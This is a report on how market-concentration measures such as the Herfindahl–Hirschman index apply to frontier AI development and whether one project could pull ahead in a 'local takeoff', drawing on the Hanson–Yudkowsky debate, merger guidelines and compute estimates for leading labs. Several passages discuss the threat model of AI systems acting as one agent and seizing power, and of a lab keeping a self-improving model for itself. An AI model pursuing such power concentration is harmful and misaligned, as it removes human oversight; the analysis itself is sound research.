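# Industrial concentration indices applied to frontier AI development

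## How concentration is measured, and what a local takeoff would be

A concentration index is a single number that measures how much a few firms dominate a market. Economists use these indices to compare industries, and antitrust agencies use them to identify mergers that need closer review. The two most common are the concentration ratio, which adds up the shares of the largest firms, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' shares. Both require a list of firms and each firm's share of some total, such as sales or output.

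A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Few organisations qualify, so the industry is a natural candidate for concentration indices. In most industries, a high index raises concerns about high prices or poor service. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry instead that one developer might pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter, which they call a local takeoff. Whether AI is a concentrated industry is a separate question from whether a local takeoff is likely, and economists devised the indices only for the first kind of question.

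### Takeoff and locality

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Much of the debate has been about how long this would take. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days and slow if it lasted decades to centuries. Some writers instead date takeoff from the point at which the world economy starts to double in ever shorter times. The definition based on ability is more useful for comparing developers because the ability of each project's systems can be assessed separately, while world output doesn't measure any single project.

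Locality is the degree to which a takeoff happens inside one project rather than across many that keep pace with one another. In the most local case, one project outruns the rest of the world, perhaps because its AI speeds up its own improvement. In the least local case, no project is ever far ahead in all areas. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which to expect in a well-known 2008 debate. Locality is distinct from speed. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would still be non-local if four developers went through it within days of each other, and a takeoff lasting twenty years could be local if one project stayed well ahead throughout. But speed affects how much a lead matters. A six-month lead matters little while AI improves slowly, but a great deal once AI goes through several generations of improvement in that time.

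Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* opens with a remark by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who now prefers to think about how concentrated AI takeoff would be instead of how fast. Ngo describes a spectrum from concentrated takeoff, "within one organization in one country", to distributed takeoff, which involves many organisations and countries. This spectrum combines two scales, organisations and countries. Three equally advanced Californian developers would be distributed by organisation but concentrated by country, so an index computed over firms would differ greatly from one computed over states.

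### Development, service provision and control

Barnett agrees with Ngo that the axis matters, and complains that people who call AI "concentrated" rarely specify what is concentrated. They could mean at least three things. One is the development of cutting-edge models, which Barnett suggests measuring by each organisation's share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Another is service provision, meaning who runs the models and sells access to them. If a handful of developers licensed their models to hundreds of companies that hosted them on their own servers, development would be concentrated but provision would not. The last is control over what AI systems do, which could range from a single head of government commanding every major system to billions of users each directing the systems they rent.

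Barnett thought, at the time of writing, that development was clearly becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence that provision was too, and that control was still fairly diffuse. So someone who calls AI highly concentrated and someone who calls it highly decentralised can both be right, if the first means development and the second means control.

The distinction matters to Barnett's view of risk. A common fear is that all the world's powerful AI systems might come to act as one agent with one goal and seize power. Barnett thinks this would require concentrated control, and that having few developers does not by itself produce a unified agent if many users direct and fine-tune the systems for their own ends. This seems right about deliberate direction. The argument is weaker for a flaw in the model itself, because every copy starts with the same flaw, and Barnett is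 relying on fine-tuning and varied instructions to make the copies differ.

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the three are links in a chain. Whoever controls development and hosting can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and the reader expected them to do so. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon could in principle overrule the customers who rent its servers, but it depends on their money and can't use all those machines itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law might protect renters of AI as they protect bank depositors. Barnett conceded that observers could misjudge where control lies, and that a government might have held it all along through its power to nationalise the companies.

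The Amazon comparison depends on Amazon having no private use for its servers that pays better than renting them out. A developer whose models could do AI research much faster than anyone else's might earn more by keeping them for itself, and its customers would then have less influence over it when that influence mattered most. The comparison is therefore rather poor evidence about takeoff, though it is good evidence about ordinary commercial conditions.

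A local takeoff is primarily a claim about development, namely that one project has abilities the others lack. Shares of computing power and rankings of the best models bear directly on that claim, while counts of users and the amount of text that models process bear on service provision. Control is harder to measure because it has no natural unit for calculating shares. The closest data are records of ownership and of who can overrule whom.

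### From shares to an index

Every concentration measure starts from a market share, which is one actor's percentage of a stated total, the denominator. Antitrust lawyers call the choice of denominator "market definition", and the arithmetic below shows why they fight hard over it.

The four-firm concentration ratio, CR4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. It is easy to compute, but industries that are not equally concentrated can have the same CR4. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a blog post on the history of these measures, describes a hypothetical industry in which one company has 50% of sales, three have 10% each and twenty have 1% each. Its CR4 is 80%, the same as that of an industry led by four firms with 20% each.

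The HHI deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ to sₙ are the percentage shares of the n firms. A monopolist scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. (Some writers express shares as fractions, in which case the index runs from 0 to 1.) The industry with the 50% leader scores 2,500 + 3 × 100 + 20 × 1 = 2,820. If the other industry also has twenty small firms of 1% each behind its four leaders, it scores 4 × 400 + 20 = 1,620.

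The economist Albert Hirschman devised the index for his 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, to measure how far countries' imports and exports depended on a few partners. Measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient already existed, but they didn't suit his purpose because they give four firms of equal size the same score as a hundred firms of equal size, even though the four are more concentrated. Hirschman wanted a number that would rise with "control by the few", whether that came from unequal shares or from a small number of firms. Orris Herfindahl arrived at nearly the same formula in a 1950 dissertation on the US steel industry, which cited Hirschman in a footnote. Hirschman's version took the square root of the sum of squared shares. According to Conversable Economist, the economist Gideon Rosenbluth credited the index to Herfindahl in 1955 and retracted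 this with some embarrassment in 1961, by which time others were calling it a Gini index. Hirschman set out the record in a short note in 1964.

One reason to square market shares, rather than cube them or weight them some other way, is that the sum of the squares can be read as a probability. Paolo Adajar, Ernst Berndt and Rena Conti explain this in a 2019 working paper quoted by Conversable Economist. Ecologists use the same sum, which they call the Simpson index, for the probability that two organisms picked at random from a habitat belong to the same species. Likewise, an HHI of 2,820 means that two randomly chosen dollars of sales have a 28.2% chance of having gone to the same firm. This interpretation doesn't depend on any theory of markets, but it doesn't make the HHI a measure of market power. Although one textbook model of competition ties the HHI to profit margins, the three economists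 call the link between the HHI and market power ambiguous.

The HHI is easier to interpret as an equivalent number of firms, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. Rosenbluth noticed in 1955 that when firms are equal in size, the index on a 0-to-1 scale is the reciprocal of their number, and M. A. Adelman's 1969 comment on the measure treated it as a "numbers-equivalent" in general. An industry of twenty-four firms with an HHI of 2,820 is as concentrated as one with about 3.5 equal firms.

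There is also an identity that separates Hirschman's two routes to control by the few:

HHI = 10,000/n + n × variance of the shares

The formula follows because the average of the squared shares equals the square of the average share plus the variance. The average share is 100/n, so multiplying through by n gives the formula. Suppose four firms have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The small number of firms contributes 10,000/4 = 2,500. The shares differ from their average of 25 by 45, −15, −15 and −15 points, so their variance is 675, and the inequality of their shares contributes 4 × 675 = 2,700. The total is 5,200, compared with 2,500 for four equal firms. CR4 is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

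### Equal scores, different leaders

For locality the interesting figure is usually the leader's share, and the HHI fixes that only within limits. With shares and index both written as fractions, the leader's share is never below the HHI and never above its square root. The floor holds because the HHI is an average of the firms' shares, weighted by those same shares, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The ceiling holds because the leader's squared share is only one term in the sum. (Hirschman's original index, with the square root, is therefore exactly the ceiling on the leader's share.)

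An HHI of 2,500 means the leader's market share is between 25% and 50%. The lower figure corresponds to four equal firms, and the upper to one firm with half the market and countless tiny rivals. This range is the widest for any HHI, and it narrows as the index rises or falls. At 5,200 the leader has between 52% and 72%, and at 9,000 between 90% and 95%. A very high HHI therefore identifies a dominant leader, but one near 2,500 is consistent with either a race among equals or a leader with no serious rival.

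| Shares (%) | CR4 (%) | HHI | Equivalent number of firms | Leader's share ÷ runner-up's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 50, then 500 firms of 0.1 | 50.3 | 2,505 | 4.0 | 500 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, then 20 firms of 1 | 80 | 2,820 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 70, then 30 firms of 1 | 73 | 4,930 | 2.0 | 70 |
| 50, 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 5,200 | 1.9 | 7 |

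The third row is Conversable Economist's example, and the other shares are invented to show the arithmetic. The fourth and fifth rows matter most for takeoff. A market split equally between two developers has an HHI of 5,000, slightly higher than one where a single developer has 70% of the total and is seventy times the size of its nearest rival. An antitrust economist may have good reasons to worry about both, but anyone asking whether one project has left the others behind would rank the second market higher. The ratio in the last column is a better measure for that question. CR4 is even less suitable than the HHI, because it is lower in both of the markets where the leader is far ahead than in any of the others.

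Published figures often name a few leading firms and group the rest as "other". Because the HHI squares each firm's market share, the missing detail has little effect on the index if the grouped firms are small. Suppose four firms hold 40, 20, 15 and 5% of the market, and the remaining 20% belongs to firms no bigger than the fourth. The named firms contribute 2,250 to the index, and the rest can add at most 100. Counting "other" as a single firm would wrongly add 400.

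The choice of denominator can distort the index much more. Four developers with 25% each give an index of 2,500. If the total is widened so that those four make up only half of it, with the other half spread thinly over small firms, each one's share drops to 12.5% and the index to about 625, though nothing about the four has changed. Halving every large share cuts the index to a quarter, so a modest disagreement about what belongs in the total can outweigh real changes in the industry.

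### The merger thresholds

US antitrust agencies judge mergers partly by HHI thresholds in the 2023 merger guidelines, which the Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines* sets out. A market with an HHI above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". If a merger leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it substantially lessens competition. They presume the same if the merger creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures are above the thresholds.

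When firms with percentage shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. If a firm with 20% of the market buys one with 5%, the index rises by 200 points. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so a market of equal firms counts as "highly concentrated" if it has five or fewer.

The 1982 guidelines, the first to use the HHI, set thresholds at 1,000 and 1,800 and treated a rise of 100 as significant. The agencies kept those figures until 2010, when they raised the trigger for the presumption to an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2023 they went back to 1,800 and 100. A merger between two of six equal firms takes the index from 1,667 to 2,222, which triggers the presumption today but would not have in 2015. The Department of Justice says the original thresholds better reflect the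 law and the risks, and cites "experience and evidence developed since" 2010 without specifying the evidence. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines in February 2025, largely for stability, and left room for later revision, according to Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026).

The European Commission instead uses its thresholds to define safe harbours, meaning mergers that are unlikely to raise concerns. *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*, from the law firm Reed Smith, summarises the older rules for mergers between competitors. A deal was probably safe if the merged firm had less than 25% of the market, or if the index after the merger was below 1,000. If the index after the merger was between 1,000 and 2,000, the deal was probably safe as long as the index had risen by less than 250. Above 2,000, the rise had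 to be less than 150.

On 30 April 2026 the Commission published a draft that kept most of this but replaced the last condition. A rise of less than 150 would protect a deal only if the merged firm had less than 50% of the market, whatever the overall index. (Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* treats the 25% line as new too, at least as a separate safe harbour, but Reed Smith lists it among the old rules.) If a firm with 60% of the market buys a rival with 1%, the index rises by 120. On the figures alone, that deal fell within the old European safe harbour but falls outside the draft's. In the United States it meets the 30% rule and is presumptively illegal. The draft in effect replaces a test of the whole market with a test of the leader's share, which can vary widely for a given value of a market-wide index.

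The Commission adopted final guidelines on 7 December 2026. They replace the 2004 and 2008 texts and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Neither that article nor EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) gives the final HHI figures, so the numbers above are from the April draft. The law firm Weil had expected only limited changes between the draft and final text (*Scale on Up*, 2026).

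### What the thresholds were never meant to measure

None of these numbers measures takeoff. Agencies use the 1,800 threshold to help judge whether the loss of competition between two particular firms will harm customers, suppliers or workers, and they treat the result as a first screen. According to Mondaq, the European draft allows other evidence to indicate harm even when a deal is below the thresholds, particularly in markets driven by innovation. American officials can count significant competitors instead of using market shares. The Department of Justice considers this most useful when shares are hard to measure or when a gap separates significant competitors from small ones, and both conditions plausibly hold in frontier AI.

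Neither a "highly concentrated" score nor one under 1,800 shows how close a local takeoff is. Five developers of equal size that matched each other's progress month by month would score 2,000, which counts as highly concentrated, even though none was ahead of the others. An index based on something easy to measure, such as revenue, can also lag and stay low while a takeoff builds, because it covers only what firms sell. A developer that kept its best system for its own research would not increase its share of sales by doing so.

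Another limitation of the thresholds is that they apply to mergers, and a developer can pull ahead without one. Suppose two developers each start with 50% of total output, and one doubles its output every six months while the other doubles every twelve. The HHI starts at 5,000. After two years, the faster developer has grown sixteenfold and the slower one fourfold, so their shares are 80% and 20% and the HHI is 6,800. After four years, the shares are about 94% and 6%, and the HHI is about 8,890. The starting HHI would have been the same if both developers were growing at the same rate, so a forecast of a local takeoff has to rest on the difference in growth rates and some reason to think it will last.

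## Whether the history of industry predicts that one AI project will pull ahead

Robin Hanson has long argued that industrial history gives little reason to expect one developer to keep outgrowing its rivals, because most innovations are small and spread between firms. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single AI to "foom", meaning it would improve itself within hours or weeks until nothing else came close. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Much of the dispute is about which past events resemble AI at all, and market data can help resolve only part of it.

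### Many small innovations

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It uses each improved version to build the next and sells almost nothing. Once its costs have fallen far enough, it suddenly enters most industries and takes them over. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

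The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else and was trying to use its tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

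Hanson later made the same point about cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, so anyone with a deep theory of cities could in principle build a better one and make a fortune. Nobody worries about a secret team doing this, because cities work well by getting lots of details right, and Hanson thinks minds are similar. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also cites more general evidence that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper, and that research on innovation finds mostly small innovations and a few bigger ones. But citations are a poor guide to secret advances, which are the case that matters here, because nobody can cite a method that its inventor hasn't disclosed.

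Small innovations also don't rule out a runaway leader. Suppose a thousand improvements each contribute 0.1% of a year's progress in AI. An HHI computed over improvements would be 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, which is very low. If one laboratory made all thousand and kept them to itself, the HHI computed over laboratories would be 10,000. Hanson's argument therefore depends on improvements spreading at least as much as on their being small.

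Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson thought the best competitor would outstrip the rest by more if quality depended on a few crucial choices, if resources were unequal, or if past wins helped with the next one. He expected leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs to narrow the gap. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added others, notably "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. The two largely agreed on what would make a takeoff local, but disagreed about which of these conditions AI would meet.

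One of Hanson's factors, the number of competitors, is directly related to concentration indices. With more competitors, the best beats the second best by less, although it beats the average by more. If each competitor's quality is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the expected gap between first and second is 1.13 standard deviations with two competitors, 0.73 with four and 0.54 with ten. On that assumption, a low equivalent number of firms is weak evidence that the leader will be further ahead. But if the curve has a thick upper tail, because a rare breakthrough is worth more than everything else put together, adding competitors widens the expected gap. Having many developers is therefore reassuring only if Hanson is right that breakthroughs of that size are rare.

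### Whether an AI project would leak

In his main reply on locality, Yudkowsky accepts most of the industrial record but disputes whether it applies to AI. He notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further and further ahead, yet national economies stay fairly close because knowledge crosses borders. China could easily import what others had already worked out, so it was growing at about 8% a year while Australia grew at about 3%. Human ancestors, by contrast, left chimpanzees ever further behind, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. A self-improving AI might be more like those ancestors, since its improvements would be changes to its own code, which other projects might not be able to see or use.

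Yudkowsky then describes two extremes. In the most local takeoff, the few leading projects publish little, and their AI designs differ so much that they can't use each other's improvements. One of them finds an algorithm that the others lack, and a late surge in ability turns its seven-day lead into one the others can't close. In the most global takeoff, very many projects have similar designs. Each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself, and laggards catch up cheaply.

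Some of these conditions can now be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum review of the two men's predictions written about fifteen years later, finds Yudkowsky more accurate on some questions but Hanson clearly right about sharing. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the variety of AI designs was a huge barrier to sharing, and that even two AIs with the same design would store what they learned in forms the other couldn't use. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge. AI designs have since converged, largely on one kind of neural network, the transformer. An improvement to transformers helps with speech, images and text alike, and engineers can sometimes merge two related models simply by averaging their internal numbers. Yudkowsky had already partly conceded the point by 2013, because open-source chess programs had improved faster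 through sharing.

But developers do not necessarily share technology that is easy to share. Korinek and Vipra observe in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an economic study of the AI market, that most AI laboratories described their model designs quite freely until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that competition has since ended this openness. So one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff has failed and another has come closer to holding. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats secrecy as the deciding factor. A single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone can then assemble a cutting-edge AI when doing so is profitable. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the foremost one could at some point be substantially ahead.

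The best available measure of leakage is lead time, the number of months the second developer needs to match the first. If lead times stay short while the leader has far more money and computing power, knowledge is probably leaking. If lead times grow, that would support Yudkowsky's position. But even a record of short lead times would come from a period in which leaders sold their best models and rivals hired their staff. Korinek and Vipra note that entrants often have to pay a premium to recruit people from the market leaders. A project that used an unreleased AI to do most of its research would leak less through both routes, but how much less can't be estimated from earlier market data.

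Hanson's success on another prediction makes the old argument less relevant. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a mind as capable as a human's might run on a desktop computer from 2008. Hanson expected ability to come mainly from accumulated content and computing resources, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits Hanson with foreseeing the growth in computing power that drove AI after 2012. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues against a scenario in which a small team starts with resources "tiny on a global scale". Such a team would not show up in any measure of market share until it was too late. Frontier developers, however, train on enormous numbers of chips, and the reasons for doubting that a tiny team could outrun the world are much weaker when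 applied to a company that already has a large share of the world's computing power.

### The giant firms that never came

In 2019 Hanson returned to the subject through economic history. His essay *How Lumpy AI Services?* begins with Marx and Engels, who expected that under capitalism each industry would come to have one main monopolist, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people found this plausible, and many still do. Hanson sees the same intuition in the fear that a few powerful AI agents will take over the world, and thinks it deserves the same scepticism.

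The scepticism rests on the economics of whether a firm makes an input itself or buys it from another firm. Each decision to make an input adds to the firm's size. Making is better when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's core decisions, or when a workable contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says this is why most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. If large AI firms are dangerous, Hanson would start by removing other things that favour size in the technology industry, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them.

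Hanson's analogy is useful, but it supports his conclusion less than he wants. The essay gives no concentration figures, and the economies in which giant firms failed to take over mostly had antitrust law, so they are not a clean test of what unregulated firms do. The prediction also had two steps. The first, domination of a single industry by a single firm, does happen, but the second, the merger of all industries into a few firms, plainly didn't. In February 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips (cited by Korinek and Vipra), which gives an HHI of at least 98² = 9,604 (this report's calculation). A local takeoff needs only the first step, in one industry. If AI eventually did all cognitive work, as Korinek and Vipra consider in their most extreme scenario, the market for AI models would be the whole economy, and the second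 step would follow from the first.

The make-or-buy test also gives mixed results for AI developers. Google designs its own AI chips, and by 2024 Amazon and Microsoft were developing theirs, which counts as making. OpenAI and Anthropic were buying computing power by renting it from cloud companies. For research, Hanson's criteria seem to favour making. Research ideas are hard to sell by contract because a buyer who has seen one no longer needs to pay for it. Training a large model also requires close coordination among the people working on it.

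There is one good argument that AI projects would still trade. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* treats the technical progress that an AI could draw on as the combined work of 30,000 people. A single human-level AI would add almost nothing to that by working on itself, so it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware each year. Trade remains the better choice until the AI is large enough to match the outside rate of progress on its own. This supports Hanson for one human-level AI, but a developer that can run very many copies may already be near the point where self-improvement becomes the better choice. It would help to know what fraction of its computing power each developer uses for its own research rather than for serving customers. If that fraction rose only at the leading developer, it would suggest that the leader had begun to find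 trade less attractive. The leader's share of revenue could then fall even as it pulled ahead, because it would be turning customers down.

### Separate services or one general system

The other half of *How Lumpy AI Services?* is about whether AI itself comes in large lumps. Hanson discusses *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report in which the engineer Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, often supplied by separate firms. One service might interpret requests, another suggest ways of carrying them out, and another test the result. Each does a task too narrow to give it a reason to take over the world. Drexler also treats doing a task well and learning how to do it as separate services. Many systems would then work on improving other systems, much as companies develop software now, and a general agent that rewrites itself would have little to add.

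Hanson quotes three critics. The writer Peter McCluskey finds the picture only mildly persuasive. People would have to break a goal such as curing cancer into smaller goals and check each one, which could delay the cure by hours or months compared with giving the whole job to an agent. McCluskey worries that such delays would tempt people to use the agent, and also suspects that modular design matters less in machine learning than in ordinary software. The AI researcher Rohin Shah accepts that services will probably come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But Shah concludes from deep learning that a system trained on a whole task outperforms one that engineers assemble from parts, so a single general agent should do better at most tasks once someone can build it. The third critic adds that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that merging services is more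 efficient if many of them need similar faculties.

Hanson recasts this debate as one about efficient size. The critics think that some tasks are so much more efficient to do together that they won't be split up, just as some people once thought that firms had to be enormous. Hanson replies that people have repeatedly overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms and huge unstructured programs. Even the best machine-learning systems have considerable internal structure, and Hanson expects systems of wider scope to need more.

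The critics have been more nearly right about the narrower question of scope. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and give health advice, and Korinek and Vipra treat these economies of scope as a basic feature of the industry. Market data could test this further by showing what share of separate AI markets, such as coding, translation and customer service, runs on each developer's models. Different leaders in different markets would fit Drexler's picture, while the same leader in all of them would suggest that general ability carries over between tasks.

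Drexler's argument has a bigger gap on locality. It concerns how AI capabilities are divided among systems, but a takeoff is local if one project pulls ahead, and one company could own every service in the collection, including those that do AI research. McCluskey describes Drexler as taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement. That may well make each system safer, but a company whose many narrow systems improved one another would still speed up as a whole, and its rivals would fall behind just as they would if it had built one agent.

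### Costs that leave room for few developers

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra start with AI developers' costs rather than the record of other industries. They describe training a large model as a big fixed cost, citing an estimate of $130 million for the computing power behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Adapting a trained model to a particular use costs much less, and running it is cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 per 100,000 tokens for its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what it cost to produce them. A developer that charges only what it costs to run a model recovers none of what it spent on training, so it needs either higher prices or patient investors.

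The fixed cost of staying at the frontier limits how many developers a market can support. Let F be that cost per year, and M what all customters together pay in a year beyond the cost of serving them. If developers are equal in size and each must cover its own costs, the market can support M/F of them, and the HHI is 10,000 × F/M. With invented figures of $60 billion for M and $10 billion for F, six developers can survive and the HHI is 1,667. If M doubles while F triples, only four can survive and the HHI is 2,500. Tripling is plausible, since Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on computing power for frontier systems grew about threefold a year over fifteen years. They say it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster.

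Korinek and Vipra compare the possible outcome of AI competition with what happened in digital platform markets, where many firms lost money for years until most were forced out and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Economists call this process tipping. It had four causes in the platform markets, and they apply to AI to different degrees. Economies of scale and scope are just as large in AI. Users are slow to switch, which protects a leader. Direct network effects are weak, because one person gains little from another's use of ChatGPT. User data improves the models but isn't the main source of better quality, and Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even favour laggards if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

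Korinek and Vipra's figures show how easy it is to mistake a commercial lead for a technical one. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google DeepMind 7%. These shares contribute 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470 to the HHI. Since Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, it is arguably better to count the two as one firm, which gives 69² + 7² = 4,810. Both totals are this report's calculations and leave out the remaining 24%, which the paper doesn't break down by firm. Either total is well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, and the market looked close to tipping. Yet OpenAI's technical lead was disappearing. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, which had no equal when Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue.

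A revenue index is still the right way to test the tipping argument. If the index rises over several years as developers leave the frontier, and the survivors' prices move well above running costs, Korinek and Vipra's concern is coming true. Steady entry at falling prices would be evidence against it. Neither result would be much evidence about a takeoff on Yudkowsky's timescale. Tipping bankrupts rivals publicly over several years, and it could leave one developer alone at the frontier without any jump in what its AI can do.

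### A feedback loop inside the leading laboratory

Korinek and Vipra also describe a cause of concentration that didn't apply to platforms. A laboratory with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next model, which will be a still better tool for building the one after that. Its lead can keep growing as long as progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and the first laboratory to have one becomes a large monopoly. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, but it follows from ordinary economics and doesn't require a tiny team or a single brilliant insight. It is also the best reply to Hanson here, because a laboratory with many AI researchers could produce thousands of small improvements itself.

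Every developer with a decent model gets some speed-up from the loop, and followers also have the advantage of knowing what works, so the loop makes a takeoff local only if the leader's extra speed outweighs that advantage. Economists' growth models make this condition precise. Yudkowsky proposed a way to think about the size of the effect in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, in response to a commenter who said that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018. He didn't know the answers. An AI developer could run something like the first experiment by giving some of its research teams last year's model. A large slowdown would mean that the loop was strong, and the developer would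 probably learn this well before any market index reflected it.

The delay between a model's first use inside the company and its release is also informative. A developer that sells its best model as soon as it is finished gives competitors much of the same help with their research, while one that holds the model back for six months keeps that help to itself. This is why Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools and making companies share research results, though they accept that safety might rule out both. If the leading developer's delays and lead time both grew, that would be considerably better evidence of a coming local takeoff than a high HHI.

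Even these measurements describe the loop only at the strength it has reached so far. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. After one more pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. The average number of new neutrons produced per neutron had gone from just under one to 1.0006. A casual observer of the earlier readings might have concluded that the count would always level off. Fermi knew better because he understood the physics and had calculated roughly where the threshold was. Nobody can yet do that calculation for AI research, so years of stable market shares and short lead times would not show whether a threshold is close or whether there is one at all.

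## Computing power used by the leading developers

If computing resources matter as much as Robin Hanson expected, a developer heading for a local takeoff would probably have far more chips than its rivals. No developer had such a lead at the end of 2025. The best figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing power ("compute") five American developers use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, followed by Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

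| Developer | Compute in December 2025, thousand H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five labs' total (%) | Share of 16 million worldwide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4 | 10.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8 | 9.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
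| Total | 6,127 | | 100 | 38.3 |

The medians and intervals come from Epoch AI, and the shares were calculated for this report. Epoch AI released the estimates on 3 September 2026, and its changelog listed no newer version a week later. The estimates stop at December 2025, so they are almost a year old, and fleets can quadruple in a year.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. But peak rate is an imperfect guide to useful work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A lab with newer chips can therefore probably serve more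 users than its H100-equivalents suggest.

### How Epoch AI arrived at the figures

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI estimates the number from power capacity, spending and chip sales. OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling around that time. It then converts gigawatts to chips using the power each type draws. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power capacity.

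The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests an even smaller fleet, since it was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The memo's figure fits what outsiders know of the data centres, since a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, apparently for Anthropic's use.

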